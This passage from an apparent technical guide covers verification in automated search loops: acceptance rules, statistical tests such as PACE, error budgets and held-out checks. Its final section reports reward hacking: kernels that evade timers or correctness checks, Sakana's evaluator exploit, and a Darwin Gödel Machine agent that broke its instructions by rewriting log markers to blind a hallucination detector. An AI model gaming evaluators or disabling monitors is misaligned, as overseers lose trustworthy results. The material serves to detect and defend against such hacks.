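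A closed loop works best when an instrument can measure the goal almost directly. Rainbow, a system described in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), made 3,648 batches of light-emitting perovskite nanocrystals. It adjusted the recipes to improve the crystals' efficiency and colour purity at six target colours, then scaled up production thirtyfold. The larger batches tested whether the recipes worked outside the small volumes used in the search.

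Experiments have errors too, and repeating a measurement reduces only the random ones. Two of the compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made contain iron and cobalt, and the predicted crystals differ from disordered ones only in how these two metals are arranged. Iron and cobalt atoms scatter X-rays almost identically, so the lines that would reveal an ordered arrangement are at most 0.04% as strong as the brightest line, and the ordered and disordered models fit equally well. More scans on the same instrument would be unlikely to show whether the crystals are ordered, and a loop that accepted any good fit could keep making the wrong crystal.

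Controls can reveal when the experiment itself has gone wrong. The binder study's controls would suit a closed loop, although the study wasn't one because its laboratory results never went back to the models. Shanehsazzadeh shuffled the designs and hid which model had produced each one and how that model had ranked it. Two outside laboratories separately made and measured the designs, except those for one target, which only one laboratory tested.

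Known binders served as positive controls. For a protein called MBP, none of the new designs bound but the known binder did, so the test worked and the designs had failed. Another target clumped together and stuck to the sensors, so Shanehsazzadeh excluded all 120 designs for it. A loop that didn't check for this could have counted them as successes. However, the controls for one target couldn't be produced, and one laboratory tested another target without any.

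Comparing a new design with an older one on the same plate removes differences between laboratories and between days. The best new design for a target called RBX1 had a dissociation constant of 3.9 nanomolar (lower values mean tighter binding). The winner of an earlier design competition, remade and measured on the same plate, had a constant of 45 nanomolar. The success rates, 28 of 90 for the new designs and 9 of 245 in the competition, are less comparable because they come from separate tests.

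### From cheap model to full trial

Simulators and experiments work best in stages, much like the evaluation cascades in code search. A team might divide its 1,000 alloy recipes like this:

| Stage | Recipes | Which ones advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator | 1,000 | The best 50, with a limit on each family |
| Slower, more accurate simulator | 50 | The best 5, plus 3 random recipes from the original 1,000 |
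| Small samples in the laboratory | 8 | The strongest 2 |
| Full-size parts in use | 2 | The one that meets the requirements |

Testing even a few designs in experiments helps a lot. In the original alloy example, the fast simulator's top choice had an average true strength of 546 MPa. If the team instead makes the simulator's top five choices and keeps the strongest, the average rises to about 557 MPa, assuming accurate measurements. That is slightly better than using the simulator alone on ten times as many recipes.

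The second model should make different mistakes from the first. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* describes a design that attached to the right part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein but in the wrong orientation. The researchers had only a weak filter when they chose their designs. AlphaFold 3, released later, predicted the actual orientation, so filtering with it would have removed the design. This is one case seen in hindsight, but it shows how a better model can make an experiment unnecessary.

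The limit on each family guards against errors that many candidates share. In the example with the badly modelled element, the fast simulator's five highest predictions would almost always come from the ten overrated recipes. A limit of two per family would leave room for three others, which would probably be stronger.

A team can use failures to correct the simulator, but only if it works out what caused them. The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its 57 target compounds. In 11 cases, the reactions were too slow, so these failures are little evidence about whether the compounds are stable. Two of the 11 formed after the researchers reground the samples and heated them to higher temperatures. Only three failures pointed to errors in the calculations. For one of them, a compound of ytterbium and molybdenum, the database's calculations used a poor setting that made a competing oxide look less stable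 than it is. Correcting the setting would probably remove the compound from the list of stable materials.

Similarly, one laboratory in the binder study couldn't produce 61 of the designs. Someone who needs a working protein can reasonably count these as failures, but they provide no evidence about whether the designs would bind as predicted.

Random samples help because testing only the top-scoring candidates makes a simulator's bias look larger than it is. If the team made the five alloys with the highest predictions and all came from the overrated family, the alloys would fall short of their predictions by about 160 MPa on average. Of that, 150 comes from the simulator's bias and the rest from selecting the highest predictions. Random recipes from the same family would fall short by 150 on average, which is the right amount to subtract from future predictions. Low-scoring candidates are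 also worth testing occasionally, since a team that tests only high scorers can't discover which good designs the model rejects.

To find out whether a simulator is good enough to choose designs, a team should test the designs it chooses. Ma and Zhao recommend repeatedly drawing a new pool of candidates, letting the simulator pick one from each pool, and testing only the picks. If 59 picks in a row succeed, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such picks fail.

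Testing random candidates takes far longer to give the same assurance. With pools of 1,000, a fault that affects one candidate in 20,000 could spoil up to 5% of the picks, and ruling out such a fault takes about 60,000 random tests. The results of either method apply only to the simulator and the kind of candidates tested, so the team has to repeat the tests after retraining the simulator or switching to a new kind of design.

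Ma and Zhao also advise accepting a design only on the basis of real tests, though a simulator may suggest candidates and even train on its own predictions. A bad simulator can then waste experiments but can't by itself cause a false acceptance. From trials on machine-learning settings with known results, they estimate that a simulator tested this way reduced the number of resource-intensive evaluations by a factor of 14 over a campaign of 100 designs, counting those used to train and test it. The saving could be quite different for alloys or proteins, where training data are scarcer and measurements less exact.

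## Setting the acceptance rule when the check can err

Tests, simulators and laboratory measurements all pass some bad candidates and reject some good ones. The damage from these errors depends on how rare good proposals are. Suppose a proposer generates 100,000 candidates, 1 in 1,000 is good, and the verifier never rejects a good one. All 100 good candidates pass. If 1% of the 99,900 bad ones also pass, the verifier accepts 1,099 candidates, of which only 9% are good. If the false-acceptance rate is 0.001% instead, about one bad candidate passes, and 99% of the accepted candidates are good.

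In general, let g be the share of proposals that are good, a the chance that a bad candidate passes, and r the chance that a good one fails. The share of accepted candidates that are good is then

g(1 − r) / [g(1 − r) + (1 − g)a].

The same formula is easier to use as a ratio of good to bad proposals. This ratio is g to 1 − g before the check, and the check multiplies it by (1 − r)/a. With no false rejections (r = 0) and a false-acceptance rate of 1% (a = 0.01), a ratio of 1:999 becomes 100:999.

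Rejecting half of the good candidates only halves the ratio, which lowers the 99% above to 98%. Making false acceptances ten times rarer multiplies the ratio by ten, and making the proposer right ten times as often has nearly the same effect. As a rule of thumb, about half of the accepted candidates are good if a equals g and false rejections are rare.

Few teams know their check's error rates, and those rates can change as a search produces more candidates that exploit flaws in the check. A team can instead estimate the share of accepted candidates that are correct by auditing a random sample of them, as METR did when it asked maintainers to review patches that had passed automated tests.

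### Trying until something passes

Suppose the proposer cannot find a correct solution, and each try has a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing the check. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent tries passes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The same arithmetic made repeated tries look attractive when the verifier never erred, but here any try that passes is a false acceptance.

If the loop can produce correct solutions and stops at the first pass, the candidate it accepts may be correct or may have passed by mistake. The formula gives the chance that it is correct. Allowing more tries makes it more likely that some candidate passes, but doesn't change that chance.

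*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on short programming tasks. Models wrote solutions until one passed the tests of a standard benchmark, and the researchers then ran a much larger hidden set of tests on the passing solutions. A larger share of the weaker models' passing solutions were wrong. For some models, even unlimited tries would have given lower accuracy than a single try by GPT-4o.

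They also gave each correct solution one point and subtracted points for each false acceptance. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with computing treated as free. The share of false acceptances rose with the number of tries because the models solved the easy tasks early, and wrong solutions to the remaining hard tasks were more likely to pass.

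In an invented example, 80 of 100 tasks are easy. Each try at an easy task has a 50% chance of being right, and a wrong try always fails the check. The model can't solve the other 20 tasks, but each try at one has a 1% chance of passing the check anyway. The loop stops working on a task once a try passes.

| Tries allowed per task | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Score with a penalty of 4 |
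|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 0.2 | 39.2 |
| 6 | 78.8 | 1.2 | 74.1 |
| 10 | 79.9 | 1.9 | 72.3 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 12.7 | 29.3 |
| 1,000 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

Six tries is the best limit here, but the right number for a real loop depends on the model and the penalty. In the study, the false-acceptance rate rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. Much of the overall effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so improving those tests might help more than limiting tries. The models are old, but the argument about the first passing candidate applies to any model.

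Later work examines which of the two errors to tolerate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers agents that propose replacements for themselves. It proves that if the agents can be sufficiently general programs, no checking procedure that always finishes can approve every real improvement and nothing else. This is a worst-case result, so a verifier for a narrow kind of change may still do very well.

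*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) covers cases where valid solutions are so rare that false rejections are worse than false acceptances. Experts have time to read only some of the candidates, but they can catch false acceptances among those they read. A trained model judges each alleged error in a solution separately and predicts whether it justifies rejection. This is meant to shorten the experts' reading list without discarding the rare valid solution.

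### Keeping whatever raises the score

When the verifier returns a score, many loops accept a candidate if it scores higher than the current version. Suppose a program has a true accuracy of 70%, and a team scores each new version on 40 questions. Luck alone moves the score by about 7 percentage points (one standard deviation). If an agent proposes 100 changes that alter which questions the program gets right but leave its true accuracy at 70%, the best score will typically be about 35 out of 40, or 88%.

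Once the rule has accepted useless changes because of a lucky score of 35 out of 40, later changes have to beat that score. A change that raises the true accuracy to 80% has only about an 8% chance of doing so, and the rule will probably reject it.

Autoresearch, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a familiar example of such a loop. A coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts a fixed set of validation text better than before. It can try about a hundred edits overnight.

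Some apparent gains in a loop like this will be luck. Training starts from random values, which slightly affect the score. Fixing those values makes a run repeatable but doesn't remove the luck, because even a useless edit can change the course of training and therefore the score. A simple precaution is to train the unedited version several times with different starting values, measure how much the score varies, and do the same for any edit that seems to help.

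Every decision also uses the same validation text, a problem that repeated runs don't address. After a hundred edits, the accepted edits may suit that text better than they suit other text. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) compares the loop to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports whatever reaches significance. Each test may look sound by itself, but the results of earlier tests determine which tests come next.

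ZayxShawn refers to two 2015 papers on this problem. In *The reusable holdout*, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues let an analyst consult test data many times, but only through a procedure that adds noise and reveals little when the test and training data give similar results. In *The Ladder*, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a competition leaderboard that reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Both methods limit how much information about the test data reaches the search.

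### PACE and the threshold of 20

PACE, which appeared in June 2026, replaces the comparison of two scores with a series of bets. It handles each candidate as follows:

1. Run the candidate and the current version on the same question. If both are right or both are wrong, ignore the question. If only the candidate is right, it wins the question, and if only the current version is right, the candidate loses.
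2. Start with an imaginary wealth of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 after each win and by 0.5 after each loss, which amounts to staking half of it on the candidate every time.
3. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the questions run out first, reject it.

Comparing the versions on the same questions keeps either one from gaining an advantage by drawing an easier set. Eight straight wins are enough for acceptance, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6 while 1.5⁷ is only 17.1. With one loss, acceptance requires 10 wins, with two losses 11, and with five losses 16.

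Accepting a candidate only when the wealth reaches 20 keeps the chance of a false acceptance to at most 5%. If a candidate is no better than the current version, each bet is fair at best, so the average wealth can't grow above 1. If more than one in 20 such candidates reached a wealth of 20 and stopped there, they alone would bring the average above 1. The general result is called Ville's inequality.

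The limit holds even if the team looks at the wealth after every question and stops whenever it likes, so statisticians call the test "anytime-valid". An ordinary significance test assumes that the team chose the number of questions in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the example of a team that watches a reliability dashboard and ships the product when the number looks good enough. Stopping this way makes the error rate of an ordinary test much higher than its stated level.

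Betting still requires each new question to be a fair bet for a useless candidate, whatever the earlier results. Eight near-copies of one question would break this condition, because a candidate that won the first by luck would probably win the rest.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Another language model proposed changes to their prompts, and the loop accepted or rejected each change based on results on 40 school mathematics questions. ZayxShawn then audited these decisions on 120 questions that the loop never used.

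In the first experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so one large improvement was available. The usual rule, which keeps any change that raises the score, accepted about three changes per run, and 30–42% of them didn't help on the audit. PACE accepted only the real improvement and needed about 18% fewer evaluations. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules raised accuracy by 57 points. With the largest model, PACE raised it by 74 points and the usual rule by 54, but the usual rule's results varied so much over five runs that the difference may be due to chance.

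In this experiment, a simpler test with the same paired questions but a number fixed in advance did as well as PACE. Most of the benefit therefore came from requiring real evidence, and betting mainly reduced the number of evaluations. When ZayxShawn made the starting instruction less harmful, so that removing it would add about 18 points, PACE gained 14 of them. The usual rule gained all 18, but 17% of the changes it accepted were false acceptances.

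The second experiment had no large improvement to find, and the models' answers varied randomly. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the audit counted 72–100% of them as false. A change with no effect also counts as false, so many of these did no harm. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, and the largest lost none. PACE accepted at most one change per model across three runs. It accepted two in total, and the reported rates suggest that both were false.

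The evidence for PACE is limited to one independent researcher's work on small models from a single family, using a loop that edited only prompts. The guarantee applies to each decision rather than to the whole run, so 100 useless candidates could produce up to five false acceptances on average.

Suppose PACE accepts every good proposal and up to 5% of bad ones. If 1 proposal in 20 is good, the formula for accepted candidates shows that about half of those accepted could be bad. If 1 in 1,000 is good, as few as 2% of those accepted may be good. In the second case, a team needs a threshold far above 20.

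PACE can also miss real improvements. A candidate that wins 60% of the decided questions is better than the current version, but with half the wealth staked on each question, six wins and four losses turn a wealth of 1 into 0.71. At that stake, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of decided questions. With a stake of one fifth, it would tend to grow at a 60% win rate, though slowly.

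### An error budget for the whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines*, a preprint by Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), proposed statistical certificates for an agent's changes to itself and a limit on errors over the whole run. It appeared eight months before PACE, which ZayxShawn believed was the first to explicitly treat such changes as a test of this kind. The preprint's name refers to an older idea, the Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving the change useful.

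Wu and colleagues set a total error budget, such as 5%, and give each candidate a share of it. One schedule allows the k-th candidate a false-acceptance rate of 5% divided by k(k + 1). These shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the run lasts, so the chance of any false acceptance in the run is at most 5%. The table combines this schedule with PACE's bets.

| Candidate | Allowed false-acceptance rate | Wealth needed | Straight wins needed |
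|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 |

The requirement grows slowly because each win multiplies the wealth. But a team with only 40 questions could rarely accept its hundredth candidate, however good it was. ZayxShawn reports a similar problem with a different correction for repeated tests, which sometimes missed the real improvement.

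Under the protocol, the team must fix the candidate and the scoring rule before drawing the test questions. Failed or interrupted tests still use up their share of the budget, and early results that helped to select the candidate don't count as evidence. The team can reuse a pool of questions if it makes a new random draw after fixing the candidate, but the guarantee then covers accuracy only on that pool.

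Wu and colleagues illustrate the risk with a numerical task where they knew the true value of every change. Each simulated run had 40 rounds, and one rule accepted any candidate that did better on eight sampled problems. Under the looser of two accuracy requirements, 76.5% of runs using this rule had at least one false acceptance. They also tested their own method on ImageNet image recognition, but that test was much smaller, with one candidate accepted and one rejected.

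*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, July 2026) builds a similar error budget into a larger system called SEA. SEA's test also accounts for the possibility that changing an agent alters the data the team later uses to judge it. For example, an agent with a new search tool may take a different path through each task. SEA subtracts a penalty for this shift from the estimated gain and keeps the current version if the evidence is insufficient. It records each decision in a certificate, which includes how much of the error budget the decision used.

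SEA's guarantee is weaker than PACE's in that Sengupta doesn't prove that the established statistical methods it uses remain valid when combined in a loop that generates its own data. The acceptance rule can also include a tolerance, which allows a change that is unlikely to be worse by more than a set amount. With a tolerance of one point, 20 accepted changes could together lower the score by up to 20 points without any of them breaking the rule.

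The experiments also provide little evidence about the test for changes to the agent's setup, because Sengupta left that test out of the live coding runs to save time. Other parts of SEA raised the number of solved tasks from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, but each result comes from a single run.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a stricter variant, in which the estimated gain minus an allowance for error must reach a minimum margin. A change that passes has probably improved the agent by at least that margin, so small losses can't accumulate in the same way. The rule also has a separate condition for tasks that the agent is supposed to keep doing well.

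### When the average rises and an important case gets worse

The separate condition is needed because an average can rise even if performance collapses on the most important cases. Suppose a candidate loses five questions about medical emergencies, then wins 30 routine ones. PACE's wealth ends at about 6,000, and the candidate passes easily. More questions of the same kinds wouldn't expose the problem, since the average really has improved.

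Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, call this aggregate-verifier inversion. It occurs when the overall score ranks two candidates in the wrong order because the higher-scoring one does damage in an important part of the problem. In their example, an AI agent tried to improve the formula that predicts how much land burns in a computer model of the world's vegetation.

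The existing formula predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. Lowering the predictions reduces this error but makes them worse in places that do burn, such as boreal forests. In one run, the agent produced an aggressive reduction and a gentler one. The aggressive version had the higher overall score, 0.6774 compared with 0.6767, but it lowered the boreal score by 0.086, compared with only 0.004 for the gentler version.

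A loss of this size is easy to miss in an average. With 20 equally weighted regions, a fall of 0.086 in one would lower the average by 0.0043, and a gain of 0.005 in each of the others would more than offset it.

A separate program monitored the agent and asked a language model to judge the regional results. The judge rejected the aggressive version and accepted the gentler one. The monitor could also restart an agent that had stopped too early, which a prompt given at the start can't do. In other runs, the agent's instructions already required regional checks, but it still produced a formula that worsened the results for the boreal regions.

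This is good evidence that inversion can happen, but it comes from one clean run, so it doesn't show how often it happens. It also doesn't show that the judge needs to be a language model, because a fixed rule against lowering any important region's score by more than 0.02 would have made the same choice. The two overall scores were also so close to each other and to the baseline that a strict statistical test on the overall score would probably have rejected both candidates.

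Comparing results case by case can also reveal changes that cancel out in the average. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrote mathematics problems so that the old answer became part of the question. Some models' average scores barely changed, even though they solved some problems only in their original form and others only in their rewritten form.

The same problem can affect the choice of a verifier. Suppose a verifier has one component that catches every error in units of measurement, and such errors cause 2% of all failures. Overall, that component separates good candidates from bad ones barely better than chance. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) finds that a component can perform this poorly overall while ranking its own kind of failure almost perfectly. It also proves that choosing components by overall performance can favour ones that detect failures another component is meant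 to catch. An audit should therefore test each component on the failures it is supposed to catch.

### Choosing the sample size, threshold and held-out check

A team can set these numbers before the search starts. It should first run the unchanged program against itself to see how large a difference appears by chance. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making programs faster, 32 unmodified programs measured between 0.923 and 1.017 times their original speed. With that much noise, a single measurement can't support a claimed speedup of 1% and could miss a real one of 5%.

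The threshold depends on how often proposals are good. Suppose a team plans to test 200 changes to a program that answers customers' questions. An audit of earlier changes suggests that about 1 in 50 helps by at least 5 percentage points, the smallest gain the team cares about, and that the rest do nothing useful. The team wants to accept 80% of the good changes and wants at least 90% of accepted changes to be good. According to the formula, the false-acceptance rate must be at most 0.18%.

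The team might round this down to 0.1%, which corresponds to a wealth threshold of 1,000 in PACE. It can then expect to accept about three of the four good changes and, on average, at most 0.2 bad ones. If even one false acceptance would be serious, the team can limit the chance of any to 5% by dividing that 5% equally among the 200 changes. Each change then has a rate of 0.025% and a wealth threshold of 4,000.

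The number of questions depends mostly on the size of the gain. Wu and colleagues give a general formula for a test with a fixed number of questions. With false-acceptance rate a and false-rejection rate r, a gain of μ requires no more than about

(2/μ²) · (√ln(1/a) + √ln(1/r))²

questions. For a 5-point gain (μ = 0.05), this comes to about 12,000. Halving the gain quadruples the number, while making false acceptances ten times rarer adds only about a quarter.

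That formula covers the worst case, in which the two versions disagree on most questions. Usually they agree on most, and betting then needs far fewer questions than the formula gives. Suppose a good change wins 7.5% of questions, loses 2.5% and ties on the rest. With PACE's bets and a threshold of 1,000, it needs roughly 730 questions for an 80% chance of acceptance. With a threshold of 4,000, it needs about 860. A test with 40 questions would be far too small, because only about four of them would produce a win or a loss.

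Testing all 200 changes on 730 questions each would take 146,000 comparisons. The team can avoid many of these by first testing each change on 50 questions and dropping any that isn't ahead. In this example, that would remove about 60% of the useless changes, but also nearly a fifth of the good ones. The full test must then start again from a wealth of 1 with a new random draw of questions, because the team used the first 50 to choose the candidates.

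Each important kind of case needs its own limit and enough questions to enforce it. With 30 questions about refunds, the standard deviation of the score from chance alone can be as large as 9 points, so a 5-point loss would be hard to see. But too many limits cause false rejections. If ten independent checks each have a 5% chance of failing a harmless change, about 40% of harmless changes will fail at least one. It is usually better to have a few well-chosen limits, each with several hundred questions.

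The held-out check should come from a separate set that neither the proposer nor the acceptance rule has used. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes verifiers, shows how to divide the data. Its developers split the tasks into three sets before searching for improvements. They tested each edit on the first two sets, kept it only if results improved on the second, and left the third out of the search. A mechanical check also rejected edits that named a particular task or benchmark. Only four edits survived 32 rounds. Because the second set guided every decision, only the third can give a fair estimate of the total improvement.

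*Vestrum* (2026) describes a search for better procedures for AI agents. In a version of the search without several of its safeguards, an edit seemed to gain three checks on one task, but the gains were luck and didn't appear when the researchers ran the task again.

At the end of the search, the team should compare the final version with the original on the held-out set, both overall and for each important kind of case. If the gain has disappeared, it should keep the original. If the team changes the search because of that result, it needs a new held-out set for the next run, since the old one has influenced the search.

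## When the search exploits the evaluator

Retesting a winner on fresh questions exposes lucky scores, which rarely repeat, but not evaluation hacks. A hack gets its score from a flaw in the evaluator, so it scores well every time the same evaluator runs it, and so do most programs derived from it. Machine-learning researchers usually call this reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

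Selection then spreads the hack. Suppose a loop generates 100 programs per round and picks their parents at random from the 20 highest scorers so far. One program gets the top score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, and four in five of its children inherit the hack. About five programs have it after one round and about 25 after two, which is enough to fill all 20 parent places. Every later program then descends from the first program with the hack. Children don't inherit a lucky score, because each child gets a new score.

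The sorting routine that dropped repeated numbers is an intermediate case. It would pass again on similar lists, but dropping repeats didn't raise its score, so selection wouldn't have favoured that behaviour.

To tell a lucky score from a hack, a team can first rerun the candidate on new random inputs. If the score holds up, the team can then test the candidate with a second evaluator that works differently, where a hack usually scores much lower.

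### What hacks exploit

Many recorded hacks come from attempts to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a graphics processor. (These are unrelated to the kernels that check proofs.) In KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, the task is to write a kernel that runs faster than a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and produces the same output.

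**Missing cases.** *Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes kernels that pass on the benchmark's inputs but silently fail on other inputs of the same declared type. The scheduler that skipped 99 of 100 transactions and the repair programs that deleted untested features also exploited things the evaluator didn't check. Missing rules can be exploited in the same way as missing tests, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists models that called ready-made library functions instead of writing a kernel.

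**Known answers.** Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found one of its models searching the web for reference solutions. *Kevin* (2025) describes a less obvious leak in KernelBench. The harness ran the reference program just before the candidate, so the candidate's output could end up in memory that still held the correct answer. A kernel that computed only part of the output could pass because the leftover values filled in the rest. Running the candidate first fixed the problem.

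A search can exploit how the evaluator measures results. In the *CUDA-L1* (2025) experiments, a model wrote kernels that did some of their work where the timer didn't register it, so the harness reported an 18-fold speedup although the calculation was no faster. Packings can also exploit measurement, by violating their constraints by as much as the numerical tolerance allows.

A candidate may be able to change the evaluator, its settings or the records it reads. *MusaCoder* (2026) lists changing benchmark settings as a known hack.

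### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that turns PyTorch code into kernels for Nvidia's processors and then improves them by evolutionary search. Sakana claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the PyTorch versions.

Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code. This let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana confirmed the exploit in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). According to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report, Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said that the real gain was closer to 10% to 100%, based on preliminary results.

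Sakana's researchers then built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which they present in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Before introducing it, they ran a newer version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks, and the kernels were on average 3.13 times as fast as PyTorch. After they excluded flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49, which is within Ha's range.

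Nearly 90 of the 200 tasks were excluded, most of them because a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had judged the reference program inefficient. Others were excluded because their outputs were so close to zero that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer, or because they barely changed with the input.

Most people would not call either of the two examples the researchers print cheating. The first task is to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, one that is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. The reference program does this inefficiently, while the kernel scales each row, as a competent programmer would. The kernel's 51-fold speedup is mostly due to the slow reference program.

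The second task ends by applying softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Here the list has only one number, so its share is always 1 and the earlier calculations can't affect the result. The kernel uses that constant and runs 124 times as fast. Its formula is correct for every input, so more correctness tests wouldn't have exposed the problem, and the task itself had to be removed.

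However, the diagonal kernel seems to have a bug. When the length of a row isn't a multiple of 128, the printed code writes zeros past the end of the row, where they can overwrite correct values. A test that only uses row lengths divisible by 128 would miss this.

Robust-kbench tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values, and estimates its running time in more than one way. On this benchmark, the system's best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. The researchers also timed kernels on input sizes that the search hadn't used. Kernels for two simple operations lost much of their speed advantage, while those for a more complex image-recognition task kept theirs.

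### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof that a change is useful with a benchmark test. The system starts with a simple coding agent that edits its own tools and working methods, but not its language model. Every new version that can still edit code is kept in an archive, and any archived version can become the parent of new ones.

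After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks used to score it, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The lower final score on the full benchmark is expected when the best of many agents is chosen using a small sample.

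Testing each evolved agent on the benchmark that its search didn't use helps to rule out hacks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Its improvements must have been fairly general, since a trick that exploits one benchmark's tests is unlikely to work on another's. The agent evolved on Polyglot provides weaker evidence, because it raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%.

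The hack appeared in a separate experiment. When the context became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. It might describe six successful tests that it had never run. The researchers asked the system to evolve an agent that no longer did this.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's program added special markers to its log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a call. Each agent's score was its average over three tasks, with a maximum of 2 points.

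One agent scored 1.67 without hacking. Agents in its lineage had tried measures such as deleting invented results from the model's output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It replaced the markers with a new log format, although its instructions said to leave them alone. The detector then had no markers to find, and the imitations continued.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents. They say agents hacked more often when they could see the code, but they don't give the rates or describe a repaired detector. Hiding the code wasn't enough because the agent still controlled the log that the detector read. A better design would have a separate program run the tools and keep its own record of every call.

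### Do more capable models hack more?

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, measured how often two models wrote programs that exploited the evaluator. The test task was to pack 26 circles into a square, using the authors' search system, Vesper. In half of the runs, a second agent read each scored program and removed any that seemed to do this. Each setup had two runs of 40 million tokens each.

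| Model | Could read past attempts | Flagged as hacks | Best score with reviewer | Highest raw score without reviewer | Best score without reviewer, ignoring scores above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | Over 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | Over 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

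A score above ten billion must be false. The areas of the circles can't add up to more than 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal. The sum therefore can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more often and therefore need more supervision. The reviewer was GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, so it could have missed hacks written by the same model. But in the runs without a reviewer, only GPT-5.2-Codex produced impossible scores, so the difference between the two models on this task is probably real.

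It is much less clear that the difference comes from capability. The models also differ in training, and two models can't establish a trend. The number of programs overstates the evidence because programs in the same run share ancestors and ideas, so two runs per setup may provide little more than two independent observations.

Some other evidence is compatible with the conclusion. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes an attempt to replicate METR's report that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the test environment of a research-engineering benchmark. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a broader study from 2026, is better suited to the question. It covers thousands of runs by three frontier models in five agent configurations and compares the scores the agents could see with results on held-out tasks. Still, without a comparison across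 many models of known ability, the conclusion remains a plausible hypothesis.

A stronger model may exploit the evaluator more or less often than a weaker one. It can find flaws that the weaker model would miss, but it can also find real improvements more easily and may follow a rule against hacking more reliably. A builder should therefore measure the hack rate again after changing the model.

GPT-5.2-Codex's best scores don't support the study's further claim that the reviewer improved its results. They were equal with and without the reviewer in one comparison, and lower with it in the other. The reviewed runs produced fewer programs because reviewing used part of the token budget. The unreviewed runs may have found their best valid packings before the hacks spread, or the islands may have preserved some programs without hacks.

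### Keeping the evaluator and its evidence out of reach

The evaluator should run where neither the proposer nor the candidate can change it. AgentDiscover does this by scoring candidates on a separate server. In Vesper, each agent had its own working copy of the files, which stopped agents from overwriting one another's work. But the starting branch also contained the evaluation code. Ishibashi and colleagues don't say whether the final scores came from a copy that an agent could edit. If so, that might explain some of the impossible scores.

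DASES, a search system from March 2026, compares a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each protected file before and after the main phases of every round, and voids the round if any fingerprint has changed. This catches edits to those files but not a candidate that interferes with the evaluator while both are running, so the two should still run in separate processes.

The evaluator should also recompute every number that affects acceptance. For the circles, a candidate should return only two coordinates and a radius for each circle, 78 numbers in all. A separate program can then check the packing and add up the radii, so a claimed score of ten billion has no effect.

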